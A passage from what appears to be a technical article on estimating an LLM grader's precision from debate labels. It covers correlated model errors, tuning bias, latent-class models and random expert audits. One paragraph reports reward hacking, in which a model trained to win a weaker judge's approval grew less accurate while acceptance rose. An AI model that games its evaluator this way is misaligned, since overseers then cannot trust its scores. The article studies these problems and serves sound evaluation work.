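A grader and a debate can also make the same errors because they share a flawed answer key or a written rule that differs from the one experts apply. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that fifteen were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. A grader and a debate that both relied on such a key would tend to accept the same wrong answers.

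Missing evidence is harder to fix. Suppose a support agent's reply promises a refund that the customer's contract rules out. If the item doesn't include the contract, the grader and the debaters will probably all accept the reply, however well the debaters argue, while an expert who looks up the contract will reject it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives some indication of how often such errors go undetected. Reviewers from a different model caught between 35% and 58% of factual errors, but only 9% to 31% of errors that depended on operational context. Stronger reviewers caught more of the context-dependent errors, so missing information was probably not the only reason reviewers overlooked them.

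### Debaters from a different model family

Building the debate from another company's models reduces the correlation between the debate's errors and the grader's, but less than one might hope.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false statement, using pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families. For most of the analysis, they read each model's verdict from its internal activations with a simple classifier called a probe. With one type of probe, the correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families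 (0.35) than within them (0.42), but the share of false statements that both models accepted was slightly higher (8.9% across families and 8.4% within them).

The reason is that correlation determines only part of the overlap. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false items, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

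The p₁p₂ term is the overlap expected by chance, and switching to a model from another family reduces it only if the new model is also more accurate.

In the dependent case from the earlier table, the grader accepts 5% of the 8,000 truly negative items and the debate accepts 20%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of these items, or 80 shared false positives. The actual 320 correspond to a correlation of 0.34, within the range Gorbett and colleagues measured. If changing the model family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and left everything else unchanged, shared false positives would fall from 331 to 261. Pseudo-precision would fall from 94.5% to 91%, still 11 points above the true 80%. Halving the debate's false positive rate while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would help more, leaving 228 shared false positives and a pseudo-precision of 89%.

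Gorbett and colleagues used probes rather than written verdicts, and turned off reasoning in the models that had it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used written verdicts from nine well-known models in seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within them, although only two pairs came from the same family. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall average from 0.39 to 0.46.

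Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) for k judges with average correlation φ. This gives 2.2 for the panel of nine. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent errors would have produced roughly 0.02%. Some of these answers may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct label was defined as the one most people chose. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

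A stricter voting rule helps somewhat. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges caught 19% of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto an item, the panel caught 31%, so it still accepted more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

Models from another family are still worth using if they are as accurate as the ones they replace, but which two models are paired can matter much more than which family they come from. Across the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A team can't tell from agreement alone where its own pair falls in that range, because two models that agree may both be wrong.

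## What tuning on debate labels adds to the error

The grader and the debate share errors even if nobody adjusts either. But a team collects debate labels to adjust the grader, and this adjustment makes the two agree more.

In a typical tuning loop, the team runs the grader on debated items and looks at where its verdicts differ from the labels. The team then rewrites the prompt or moves the score threshold to remove some of those differences, and runs the grader again. After several rounds, the team keeps the version that matches the labels best. A language model can do the rewriting, and programs called prompt optimizers automate the whole loop.

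Tuning by eye, without labels, is a poor alternative. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to improve a prompt for rating the sentiment of tweets, guided only by the model's output. After four or more revisions, only nine had made the prompt more accurate.

Tuning on debate labels can inflate pseudo-precision through selection (the best version was partly lucky), imitation (the grader learned the mistakes in the debate labels) and filtering (the team dropped items the debate couldn't settle). Fresh debate labels correct only for selection.

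### Selection: the best of many prompts

Suppose a team tries 50 prompts that all have a pseudo-precision of 90%, and scores each on 200 positives. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will on average be

90% + κ × 2.1 points

where κ is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.0 for 4 prompts, 1.8 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. The best of the 50 will therefore show about 95%, although it is no better than the others.

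The errors are rarely independent, because the prompts are usually rewrites of one another and the team scores them on the same items. An easy batch raises every score, so it doesn't help any one prompt win. If this shared error makes up half the variance, the best prompt will score about 93.4% on a batch of average difficulty.

Some of the winner's lead may also be real. If the prompts' true pseudo-precisions vary with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the errors are again independent, the winner will score nearly 97%, and about half of its lead over the average will remain on new items.

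Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school mathematics problems. Each loop kept a rewrite only if it scored better on a fixed set of items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

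The same problem appeared in GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own scores implied an improvement of 18.8 points on the bank queries, but the real improvement was 1.2 points. Testing a loop's first and last instructions on 64 items the loop had not used removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

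A team can also estimate how much its best prompt would appear to gain by luck alone. To do this, Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, resampled the test items 4,000 times, using the same resample for every prompt, which preserved the correlation between their scores. In each resample, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain over the starting prompt from its resampled gain and recorded the largest difference. The average of these largest differences is the gain to expect from the best prompt if none is truly better than the starting prompt.

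On a set of toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected from luck alone. On another benchmark, the best prompt gained more than expected from luck. These gains were in accuracy on the worst-scoring group of items, which is a noisy measure. For accuracy over the whole test set, the gain from luck was only about a third as large.

Tuning can also fit a prompt to one model's quirks. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 outputs by hand and revised a judge prompt until a DeepSeek model's verdicts matched their labels better. On 108 new outputs, DeepSeek's weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) fell from 0.555 to 0.350. A Kimi model with the same prompt stayed at 0.71, probably because nobody had fitted the prompt to its mistakes.

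To remove selection optimism, the team scores the chosen grader once on new items with new debate labels. Repeating the debates on the old items isn't enough, because the prompt may contain rules that happen to suit those items.

### Imitation: learning the debate's mistakes

New labels from the same debate contain the same kinds of mistake as the old ones. If the grader has learned to accept a type of wrong answer because the debate accepts it, the grader and the new labels will both count new answers of that type as correct.

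Suppose an earlier version of the grader in the invented example also marked 2,000 items positive, 400 of them wrongly, and the debate confirmed 1,540 of the true positives and 240 of the false ones. Its pseudo-precision was then 89%. Tuning raised this to 94%, mostly by replacing 80 false positives that the debate rejected with 80 that it accepted, while precision stayed at 80%. In the identity for the gap, shared false positives rose from 12% to 16% of the grader's positives, and wrongly rejected items fell from 3% to 2%.

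Tuning can even make precision worse. A grader that copied the debate labels perfectly would have a pseudo-precision of 100% on any set of items, old or new. But across the whole collection it would accept the debate's 1,600 false positives along with its 1,800 true positives, so its precision would be 53% (1,800 out of 3,400).

Trained classifiers do inherit such weaknesses. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), small classifiers trained on an LLM's labels did poorly on rare classes, as did the LLM itself.

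If the team tunes the grader by adding labelled examples to its prompt, those examples can pass on a bias too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among a judge's examples. A skew towards "yes" inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. An equal skew towards "no" had no comparable effect. Labels from an overly lenient debate will tend to skew towards "yes". Using equal numbers of each label removes the skew, but not any wrong labels.

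The clearest evidence that agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions comes from training on majority votes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, the most common final answer served as the label, and solutions that reached it earned a reward.

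At first, accuracy on three competition benchmarks rose at least as much as it did under training with the true answers. Then accuracy and the share of correct rewards fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers varied the main training settings across five rewards of this kind, and nearly all the runs eventually declined. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

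The reason is visible in the update rule. If the majority answer has probability p, a full update raises it to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer at 60% rises to 80% and then to 92%. (Real training steps are smaller but go in the same direction.) Whether the answer is right doesn't enter the formula. In a related experiment that rewarded the model's confidence on 25 separate problems, training changed whether its preferred answer was correct on only three. On the other 22 it strengthened the initial preference, right or wrong.

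These labels came from the model in training and changed along with it. Debate labels that a team collects once don't change, so tuning on them can't create the same runaway feedback loop. A team that retunes its grader, uses it as the debate's judge and then collects new labels would come close to recreating that loop.

Training on fixed labels can still do harm. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) fine-tuned a vision model on its own majority answers to 250 chart questions. With one image per question, accuracy on chart types left out of training fell by 8 to 19 points in all five runs. On types where the majority answer was already wrong, notably scatter plots, training reinforced the wrong answer.

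Other results are more encouraging. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that, on two standard mathematics benchmarks, training on debate majorities usually worked as well as training on true answers, or better. Those majorities were probably right most of the time. Imitating debate labels helps a grader when the labels are better than its own verdicts, as they evidently were for Mazza and Levi's small guardrail model.

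Debate also withstands optimization better than a single judge does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to write mathematics solutions that a weaker judge would accept. With the judge alone, acceptance rose while the solutions became less accurate and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less closely. With a critic arguing against each solution, the verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer, and peak accuracy was about 2 points higher. The critic needed a word limit, though, because in early runs it won almost every debate by writing at length. If a team tunes on model-made labels, debate labels are probably safer than a single judge's.

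### AutoRefine: cleaning the labels before tuning

One way to limit imitation is to remove doubtful labels before the grader learns from them. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *AutoRefine*. Their grader is an LLM judge that passes or fails code changes written by AI agents. The labels come from what later happened to each change, such as whether its tests passed or whether engineers merged or abandoned it.

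The loop works as follows:

1. The judge grades about 125 training changes, and the system scores its verdicts with Scott's pi. Like Cohen's kappa, pi corrects for chance agreement, but it calculates chance from the verdicts and labels pooled together.
2. For each disagreement, an LLM reads the judge's reasoning next to the label and proposes edits to the prompt. It has to pair every new reason to fail a change with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything.
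3. A second LLM call applies the edits within a length limit.
4. After at most five rounds, the system keeps the prompt that does best on a separate validation set.

Before the first round, a "teacher" model can review the training labels. It gets the same evidence as the judge, plus the label. If the evidence explains the label, the teacher writes an explanation, which the system later uses to work out why the judge was wrong. If not, the teacher abstains and the item drops out of training. The teacher can also correct a label, but it did so for only 2 of 512 merged or abandoned changes.

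Shahidi and colleagues first tested the loop with labels from running the code's tests. They trusted these labels enough to leave out the teacher. On 85 held-out tasks, 13 of them failures, tuning raised the pi of a judge that scores changes against a rubric from 0.36 to 0.60. Moving the threshold could not have achieved this, because even the best threshold for the old prompt, chosen on the test set itself, gave only 0.42. With "fail" verdicts counted as positives, the judge's precision rose from 42% to 68%.

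They also tuned a simpler judge that returns only pass or fail. Its pi rose from 0.46 to 0.54, but the precision of its "fail" verdicts dropped from 80% to 53%, because it caught more failures but also raised more false alarms. The counts are small, but they illustrate that tuning for overall agreement can lower precision even when the labels are right.

The researchers tested the teacher by flipping a quarter of the labels on 185 merged and abandoned changes. The teacher's abstentions cut the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%. It set aside 13 of the 24 good changes mislabelled as failures, but only 3 of the 22 failing changes mislabelled as passes. The researchers had designed it to catch the first kind of error more often, because they cared most about not losing good changes.

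This is a problem for debate labels because the teacher mostly let through wrong "yes" labels, which produce shared false positives. Shahidi and colleagues also flipped labels at random, whereas a debate's wrong "yes" labels tend to go to persuasive answers. A teacher with the same prompt would probably catch even fewer of those. A prompt that told the teacher to be suspicious of "yes" labels might do better, but Shahidi and colleagues did not test one.

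Meta's labels also contain information from outside the models. A failed test can train the judge on a fault that no model detected. A debate usually works from the same text as the grader, so its labels can reflect better reasoning about that text but add no new facts. The tuning loop and the decision never to clean the validation set both carry over to debate labels with little change.

### Filtering: leaving out the disputed items

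Cleaning the validation set can make a useless grader look excellent. In one experiment at Meta, the judge could not see the correct version of the code. When Shahidi and colleagues later ran the teacher on the validation set, it abstained on 12 of the 13 failing changes and none of the 72 passing ones. On the full set, a judge that passed everything would have a precision of 72 out of 85, or 85%, for its "pass" verdicts. With those 12 changes removed, its precision would be 72 out of 73, or 99%.

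Forensic science has a well-documented version of the same problem. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, had 228 examiners decide whether pairs of cartridge cases came from the same gun. Examiners could also answer "inconclusive", and did so in 21% of comparisons. When the cases came from different guns, examiners correctly said so in 99.1% of comparisons if inconclusive answers are left out, but only 63.5% if they are counted. Inconclusive answers were far more common for different guns (36%) than for the same gun (6.5%), so leaving them out changed the mix of same-gun and different-gun pairs.

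Discarding split verdicts has the same effect on pseudo-precision. Suppose the team in the invented example dropped 200 of the 2,000 positives because the judges were divided, and the debate's final verdict would have been "yes" on half of them. Pseudo-precision would rise from 94% to 99% (1,780 of the remaining 1,800). If experts would confirm 100 of the dropped items, precision would be 83% on the remaining items and still 80% on the full 2,000.

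*CancerGUIDE* (2025), which tests models on cancer treatment guidelines, uses both conventions. It counts inconsistent cases as wrong when it takes labels from one model's repeated answers, but leaves them out when it takes labels from agreement between models. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because disputed cases lower only the first.

Dropping disputed items from the tuning set is easier to defend. *MILES* (2026), which trains a system on labels from a model's repeated answers, found that on every benchmark the labels it was confident about were more accurate than the labels overall. The harm comes from reporting a score on the same filtered items. A team that can't avoid this should also report the score with every disputed positive counted as a "no". In the example, that score is 1,780 out of 2,000, or 89%.

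### Which items to keep apart

A team needs four separate sets of items:

| Set | Labels | Use | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Debate | Finding disagreements and revising the grader | How well the grader fits these items |
| Selection | Debate | Choosing among versions | Which version matches the debate best, with a score that is too high |
| Fresh test | Debate | Scoring the chosen version once | Pseudo-precision without selection optimism |
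| Audit | Experts | Checking a sample of the chosen version's positives | Precision |

When labels are scarce, researchers often use nested cross-validation, which rotates the same items between choosing a version of the grader and scoring it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes it for social scientists. Debate labels are easy enough to produce that a team can usually run more debates for a fresh test set instead. Disputed items should stay in both that test set and the audit.

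If the score is lower on the fresh test set than on the selection set, the likely cause is selection. A further drop in the audit reflects errors that the grader shares with the debate. The audit can't show which of those errors tuning added unless experts also label some of the untuned grader's positives. These extra labels are worth paying for only if the team wants to know whether tuning helped, since the final grader's precision is the same wherever the errors came from.

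The audited items must also stay out of tuning. If the team revises the prompt to fix the mistakes the experts found, those items become part of the tuning set, and the revised grader needs a new audit.

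## Whether precision can be recovered without experts

More automated judges can replace the expert audit if the judges' errors are independent. The team can then detect errors that the grader shares with a single debate. If the judges' errors aren't independent, the same votes fit many different values of precision, and the team can't tell which is right.

### Counting the unknowns

In the invented example, the grader and the debate each give a verdict on all 10,000 items:

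| | Debate yes | Debate no |
|---|---|---|
| Grader yes | 1,880 | 120 |
| Grader no | 1,520 | 6,480 |

The four counts add up to 10,000, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: the base rate, and for each source, the share of truly positive items it rejects and the share of truly negative items it accepts.

If the grader's and the debate's errors were independent given the truth, the counts would fit equally well with either a perfect grader, whose precision is 100%, or a perfect debate and a grader with 94% precision. If we add only the assumption that the debate does better than chance, any precision from 93% to 100% is possible. The true precision of 80% lies outside this range because the errors in the example are not independent.

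Adding a third source gives as many free numbers as unknowns. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, which gives seven free numbers, and there are now seven unknowns. In general, k sources give 2ᵏ − 1 free numbers and 2k + 1 unknowns, so with three or more sources there are at least as many free numbers as unknowns.

But the count of 2k + 1 unknowns assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If errors can be correlated, it takes 2ᵏ − 1 numbers to describe how k sources vote on truly positive items and another 2ᵏ − 1 for truly negative items. With the base rate, three sources have 15 unknowns, but their votes provide only seven free numbers, and the gap grows with each added source.

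*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without some limit on the dependence between models, votes from any number of them are compatible with any share of truly positive items from 0 to 100%. This is because the models might vote in exactly the same way on truly positive and truly negative items, and then their votes contain no information about the truth. Assuming that positive items draw at least as many yes votes as negative ones doesn't exclude this case. A method whose 95% intervals were valid under every possibility would have to return "0 to 100%" at least nine times in ten. If the items are the ones the grader marked positive, the share that are truly positive is the grader's precision.

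### Latent-class models

Statisticians have long estimated error rates without an answer key by assuming independence. A latent-class model supposes that the items fall into two hidden groups and that the sources vote independently within each group. The best-known version is the one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

1. Guess each item's label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate every source's error rates as if the guesses were correct.
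3. Recalculate the probability that each item is positive, giving more weight to sources with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

With exactly three sources, the answer also follows from a short calculation, which Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, set out. Let π be the base rate, and let J be the share of truly positive items that a source accepts minus the share of truly negative items that it accepts. Under independence, the covariance between the verdicts of sources 1 and 2 is

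c₁₂ = π(1 − π) J₁J₂

and the three-way version of the covariance is

t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) J₁J₂J₃

Dividing t² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J. If the result is r, then π(1 − π) = 1 / (r + 4), and the error rates follow.

Suppose the team in the invented example adds a third judge. The last column shows the expert verdicts, which the team can't see.

| Grader | Debate | Third judge | Items | Truly positive, by the model | Truly positive, by experts |
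|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,678 | 1,676 | 1,410 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 202 | 186 | 150 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 42 | 34 | 20 |
| Yes | No | No | 78 | 4 | 20 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 230 | 88 | 120 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,290 | 10 | 120 |
| No | No | Yes | 650 | 2 | 50 |
| No | No | No | 5,830 | 0 | 110 |
| Total | | | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The three covariances are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.1024, and t is 0.0576. So r is 2.25, π(1 − π) is 0.16, and the base rate is either 20% or 80%. There are always two solutions, because swapping the "yes" and "no" labels of the hidden groups leaves the votes unchanged. If we assume the judges do better than chance, the base rate is 20%. The grader's J is then √(0.12 × 0.12 / (0.16 × 0.1024)), or 0.94, and it accepts 95% of the truly positive items and 1.25% of the others. Its estimated precision is 95%.

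The true figure is 80%, so the estimate is slightly less accurate than the 94% the team started with. Most of the error comes from the top row. Three independent judges would hardly ever accept the same wrong answer, so the model counts all but two of the 1,678 unanimous items as truly positive. Experts would reject 268 of them. In effect, the model has sorted the items by whether they look right to a language model, which explains the votes better than actual correctness does.

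There is no obvious warning sign, because the estimated base rate is exactly correct and the model reproduces all eight counts. A fourth source would provide extra counts for testing independence. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, suggest solving the equations for each of the four possible trios and comparing the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the errors are not independent. But if the fourth judge also responded to whether an item looks right, the test would not detect the dependence, because all four trios would agree on 95%.

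Collecting more items doesn't solve the problem either, because the team would only get a narrower interval around the wrong number. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining judges' ratings, notes that when the class model is wrong, its estimates converge on the closest fit a model of that form can achieve.

### How the models perform in tests

Latent-class estimates can be good when the classifiers are designed to make nearly independent errors. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024), three small neural networks sorted 20,000 US census records by employment status. Each network was trained on different records and different facts about people, and the correlation between their errors was only about 0.02. Based on the published counts, one network gave the first of the two labels to 2,838 records. Treating the majority vote as correct would put the network's precision on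 that label at 62%. The algebraic solution put it at 31%, and the true figure was 35%.

A team could imitate this by showing each judge a different part of the item. The judges would be less accurate, as the census networks were (about 65% accurate), and a short answer might be impossible to judge from a fragment. Debaters and a grader that read the same text don't have this separation.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tested what happens when tests' errors are not independent. They simulated 1,000 groups of 500 patients, each of whom took five tests. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth, a bacterial culture, erred independently and correctly cleared 99% of healthy patients. A model that assumed all five tests erred independently underestimated this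 figure, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8% of the simulations. When the culture found an infection that all the blood tests had missed, the model probably tended to count it as the culture's mistake. The accuracy of an independent judge on a panel of similar models could be underestimated in the same way.

Modelling the dependence among infected patients raised that coverage to 97%, but the researchers had specified which tests were related. Assuming independence was still better than treating the culture as perfect, in which case none of the intervals for the blood tests' specificity contained the true value. A latent-class model can therefore improve on a single imperfect reference, particularly if at least one source really is independent.

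The error caused by dependence between judges can also be small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of a three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent. Expert labels on a random 10% of the items kept the error below 1 point at every level of dependence. Real judges may be more dependent than the simulated ones, whose dependence reached at most 0.23. An earlier analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues found values of 0.41 to 0.70 for judges of web agents, though the two scales may not match exactly.

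Larger panels don't remove the problem. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a rule that assumes independence can keep mislabelling a constant share of items however many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance. Their alternative estimates the links between pairs of judges, and it labelled items more accurately than the classical methods on three real tasks. It assumes that all links are pairwise. With k judges, that leaves k² + k + 1 unknowns if the links can differ between truly positive and truly negative items, and a panel needs at least five judges for its votes to supply that many free numbers. Even then, the two groups the method finds could be items that look right and items that look wrong, rather than truly positive and truly negative ones.

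### The Touché analysis

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) compared this kind of estimate with human labels on real judgments. The data came from Touché 2025, a competition in which systems argued with a simulated user and human annotators decided whether each reply met four criteria. One criterion, Quality, required a reply to be factually correct and supported by evidence. Miyaguchi and Johnston analysed 4,000 replies that six LLM judges had also scored. They fitted a relative of the latent-class model to the judges' scores and ten simple measures such as length, and allowed for dependence between related sources.

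On Quality, the estimated accuracy averaged 0.687, while the judges' mean official F1 was 0.244. The estimated accuracy measures agreement with a consensus that the model inferred, and it counts both "yes" and "no" verdicts. F1 measures agreement with the annotators, leaves out correct rejections and depends on the base rate. A judge can therefore have an accuracy of 69% and a low F1 if few replies are truly positive.

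For a closer comparison, the official results include a baseline evaluator that apparently passed every reply. Its precision on Quality was 24%, so about 24% of the replies met the criterion. With that base rate, the published precision and recall imply that the six judges agreed with the annotators on only about 17% to 44% of replies. Miyaguchi and Johnston's method still differs in that they split each judge's scores at the median before fitting their model, but this is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

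The judges' precision on Quality was 15% to 18%, lower than if they had picked replies at random. In one exchange, the user argued that the Earth is round and the system, which was supposed to oppose the user, agreed. All six judges passed the reply on all four criteria, and the annotators failed it on all four. Some of the disagreement on Quality may be due to the criterion itself, which Miyaguchi and Johnston consider too broad. Accounting for dependence raised the rank correlation between the judges' estimated accuracy and their official F1 on Quality only from 0.22 to 0.29.

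### Borrowing the debate's error rates

A team could instead test its debate on a benchmark with known answers and use the measured error rates to correct the 94%. If the debate accepts 90% of truly positive items and 20% of truly negative ones, as it does over the whole invented collection, and its errors are independent of the grader's, then

precision = (0.94 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 106%

An impossible answer can at least reveal that an assumption is wrong, although *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found in simulations that small samples and very high or low base rates can also cause one. A wrong answer is more dangerous when it is plausible. If pseudo-precision had been 88%, the same formula would have given 97%, and the team would have had no reason to doubt it.

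The formula fails here because the debate labels the grader's false positives as positive far more often than it does truly negative items in general. Error rates can also change with the kind of item. In the web-agent data that Ameur and colleagues cite, one judge recognized 84% of successful runs among the shortest third and 18% among the longest third. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating error estimates against known answers for each pair of model and judge.

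### What disagreement can prove

Even without experts, the disagreements between the grader and the debate set a minimum for their combined error rate, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. In the example they disagree on 1,640 of the 10,000 items, so their error rates must add up to at least 16.4%. At least one of them therefore has an accuracy of 91.8% or less, however correlated their errors are.

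*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalizes this into an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy for each label, and a program checks every possible answer key. If no key would let all the judges meet the minimums, at least one judge must fall short, though the alarm can't identify which one.

The principle is sound, but the paper's worked example is wrong. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each graded 25 comparisons as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie, and the paper concludes that they can't both be at least 50% accurate on every label. But if the panel's grades were all correct, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of 4 first-answer wins, 10 of 18 second-answer wins and all 3 ties. Both graders would then be at least 50% accurate on every label, so these counts shouldn't have triggered the alarm.

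This kind of alarm can never certify a grader. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that complete agreement rules out no evaluation. On the grader's 2,000 positives, the 120 disagreements imply only that at least one of the two figures, the grader's precision or the debate's accuracy on those items, is 97% or lower. Tuning the grader to match the debate weakens the alarm further because it removes the disagreements.

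### Bounds from an assumed limit on label error

A team that can't determine the debate's error rate might be willing to assume an upper limit. If at most 10% of the debate labels on the grader's positives are wrong, precision can differ from pseudo-precision by at most 10 points. A pseudo-precision of 94% then implies a precision between 84% and 100%. This range holds even if the errors are correlated, as long as the limit is right. In the example, 18% of the labels (360 of 2,000) are wrong, so the range misses the true precision of 80%. A limit of 18% would have given a range of 76% to 100%, which includes the true precision but isn't very informative.

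Separate limits for the two kinds of error can narrow the range. Chen and colleagues show that if the debate rejects at least a share b of the false positives and accepts at least a share a of the true ones, then

(0.94 + b − 1) / b ≤ precision ≤ 0.94 / a

With the true rates on the grader's positives (a = 97.5% and b = 20%), precision lies between 70% and 96%. A team that took b from a general benchmark would use 80% instead and conclude that precision is at least 92.5%. The values used for a and b have to hold on the grader's own positives, where the debate is weakest.

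*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) derives similar bounds for medical tests. Suppose a reference test is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, half the patients test positive on each test, and a new test agrees with the reference on 90% of patients. The new test's true sensitivity could be from 80% to 100%. If the new test also repeats at least half of the reference's mistakes, the range shrinks to 80% to 90%. So assuming shared errors, which is reasonable for a grader and a debate, lowers the upper bound but doesn't raise the lower one.

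Such bounds can be useful when the limit comes from good outside evidence. A widely used COVID-19 antigen test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with PCR. Obradović put the true share missed between 20% and 23.9%, assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. Evidence about a reference test can come from autopsies or how patients respond to treatment. A team grading code might similarly learn about its debate from failures after release, but many teams have no such source for their items.

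### Which assumptions a team can check

| Method | Result in the example (true precision 80%) | What it assumes | Can the team check this without experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-class model with three sources | 95% | Errors are independent given the truth, and judges beat chance | Extra sources can disprove independence but can't confirm it |
| Correction with benchmark error rates | 106% | Errors are independent, and the rates carry over to these items | Only an impossible result gives it away |
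| Limit of 10% on label error | 84% to 100% | The limit holds on the grader's positives | Not from the votes; outcomes outside the models may help |
| Consistency alarm | Grader or debate is at most 91.8% accurate | Every item has one correct label | Nothing about the errors needs checking, but the alarm gives no estimate of precision |

The methods that produce a single figure all depend on how the models' errors relate to the truth, which the team can't determine from the votes. Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit as the default whenever there is a budget for one, with the judge panel as a secondary analysis. An audit also has assumptions, but the team can ensure that the most important one holds by drawing the sample at random with known probabilities.

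## A one-time audit of a random sample of positives

Precision is the share of the grader's positives that are correct, so the direct way to estimate it is to have experts check a random sample of them. This estimate doesn't use the debate labels, so it remains valid even if the grader and the debate make exactly the same mistakes.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the grader. The team records the model version, prompt and threshold, and changes none of them until the audit ends.
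2. List every positive. The team runs the frozen grader on the whole collection and saves the 2,000 items it marks positive, including any that split the debate.
3. Draw a random sample, say 200 items, so that every positive has the same one-in-ten chance of selection.
4. Hide the verdicts. The experts get the item and the rule, but not the grader's verdict, the debate's verdict or the arguments.
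5. Label. At least two experts judge each item independently.
6. Settle disagreements. The experts discuss the items they disagree on, or another expert decides, still without seeing the models' verdicts.
7. Compute. The share of the sample that the experts confirm is the estimate of precision, and the team reports it with an interval.

The list in step 2 has to contain the grader's own output, and this can be easy to get wrong. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) examined a system for checking Japanese care notes. The developers had planted errors in the notes, and the software stored these errors under a name that suggested they were an LLM judge's findings. Reviewers confirmed 22 of them and rejected 9, so standard scoring code would have reported a judge precision of 71%. That figure would have described the planted errors, because the records contained no judge output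 for those items.

The sample also has to be random. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice of validating a judge on whichever items are convenient. The choice of items can matter a great deal. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked an automatic scorer that flags chatbot replies making unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. In a sample with extra difficult cases, the scorer's precision was 68% (111 of 163). In a sample balanced to represent the study, it was 87% (120 of 138). Another language model supplied the reference labels, so neither figure is precision against experts, but a team that audited only hard cases could be misled by a similar amount. (A team can oversample risky positives on purpose if it weights the results accordingly.)

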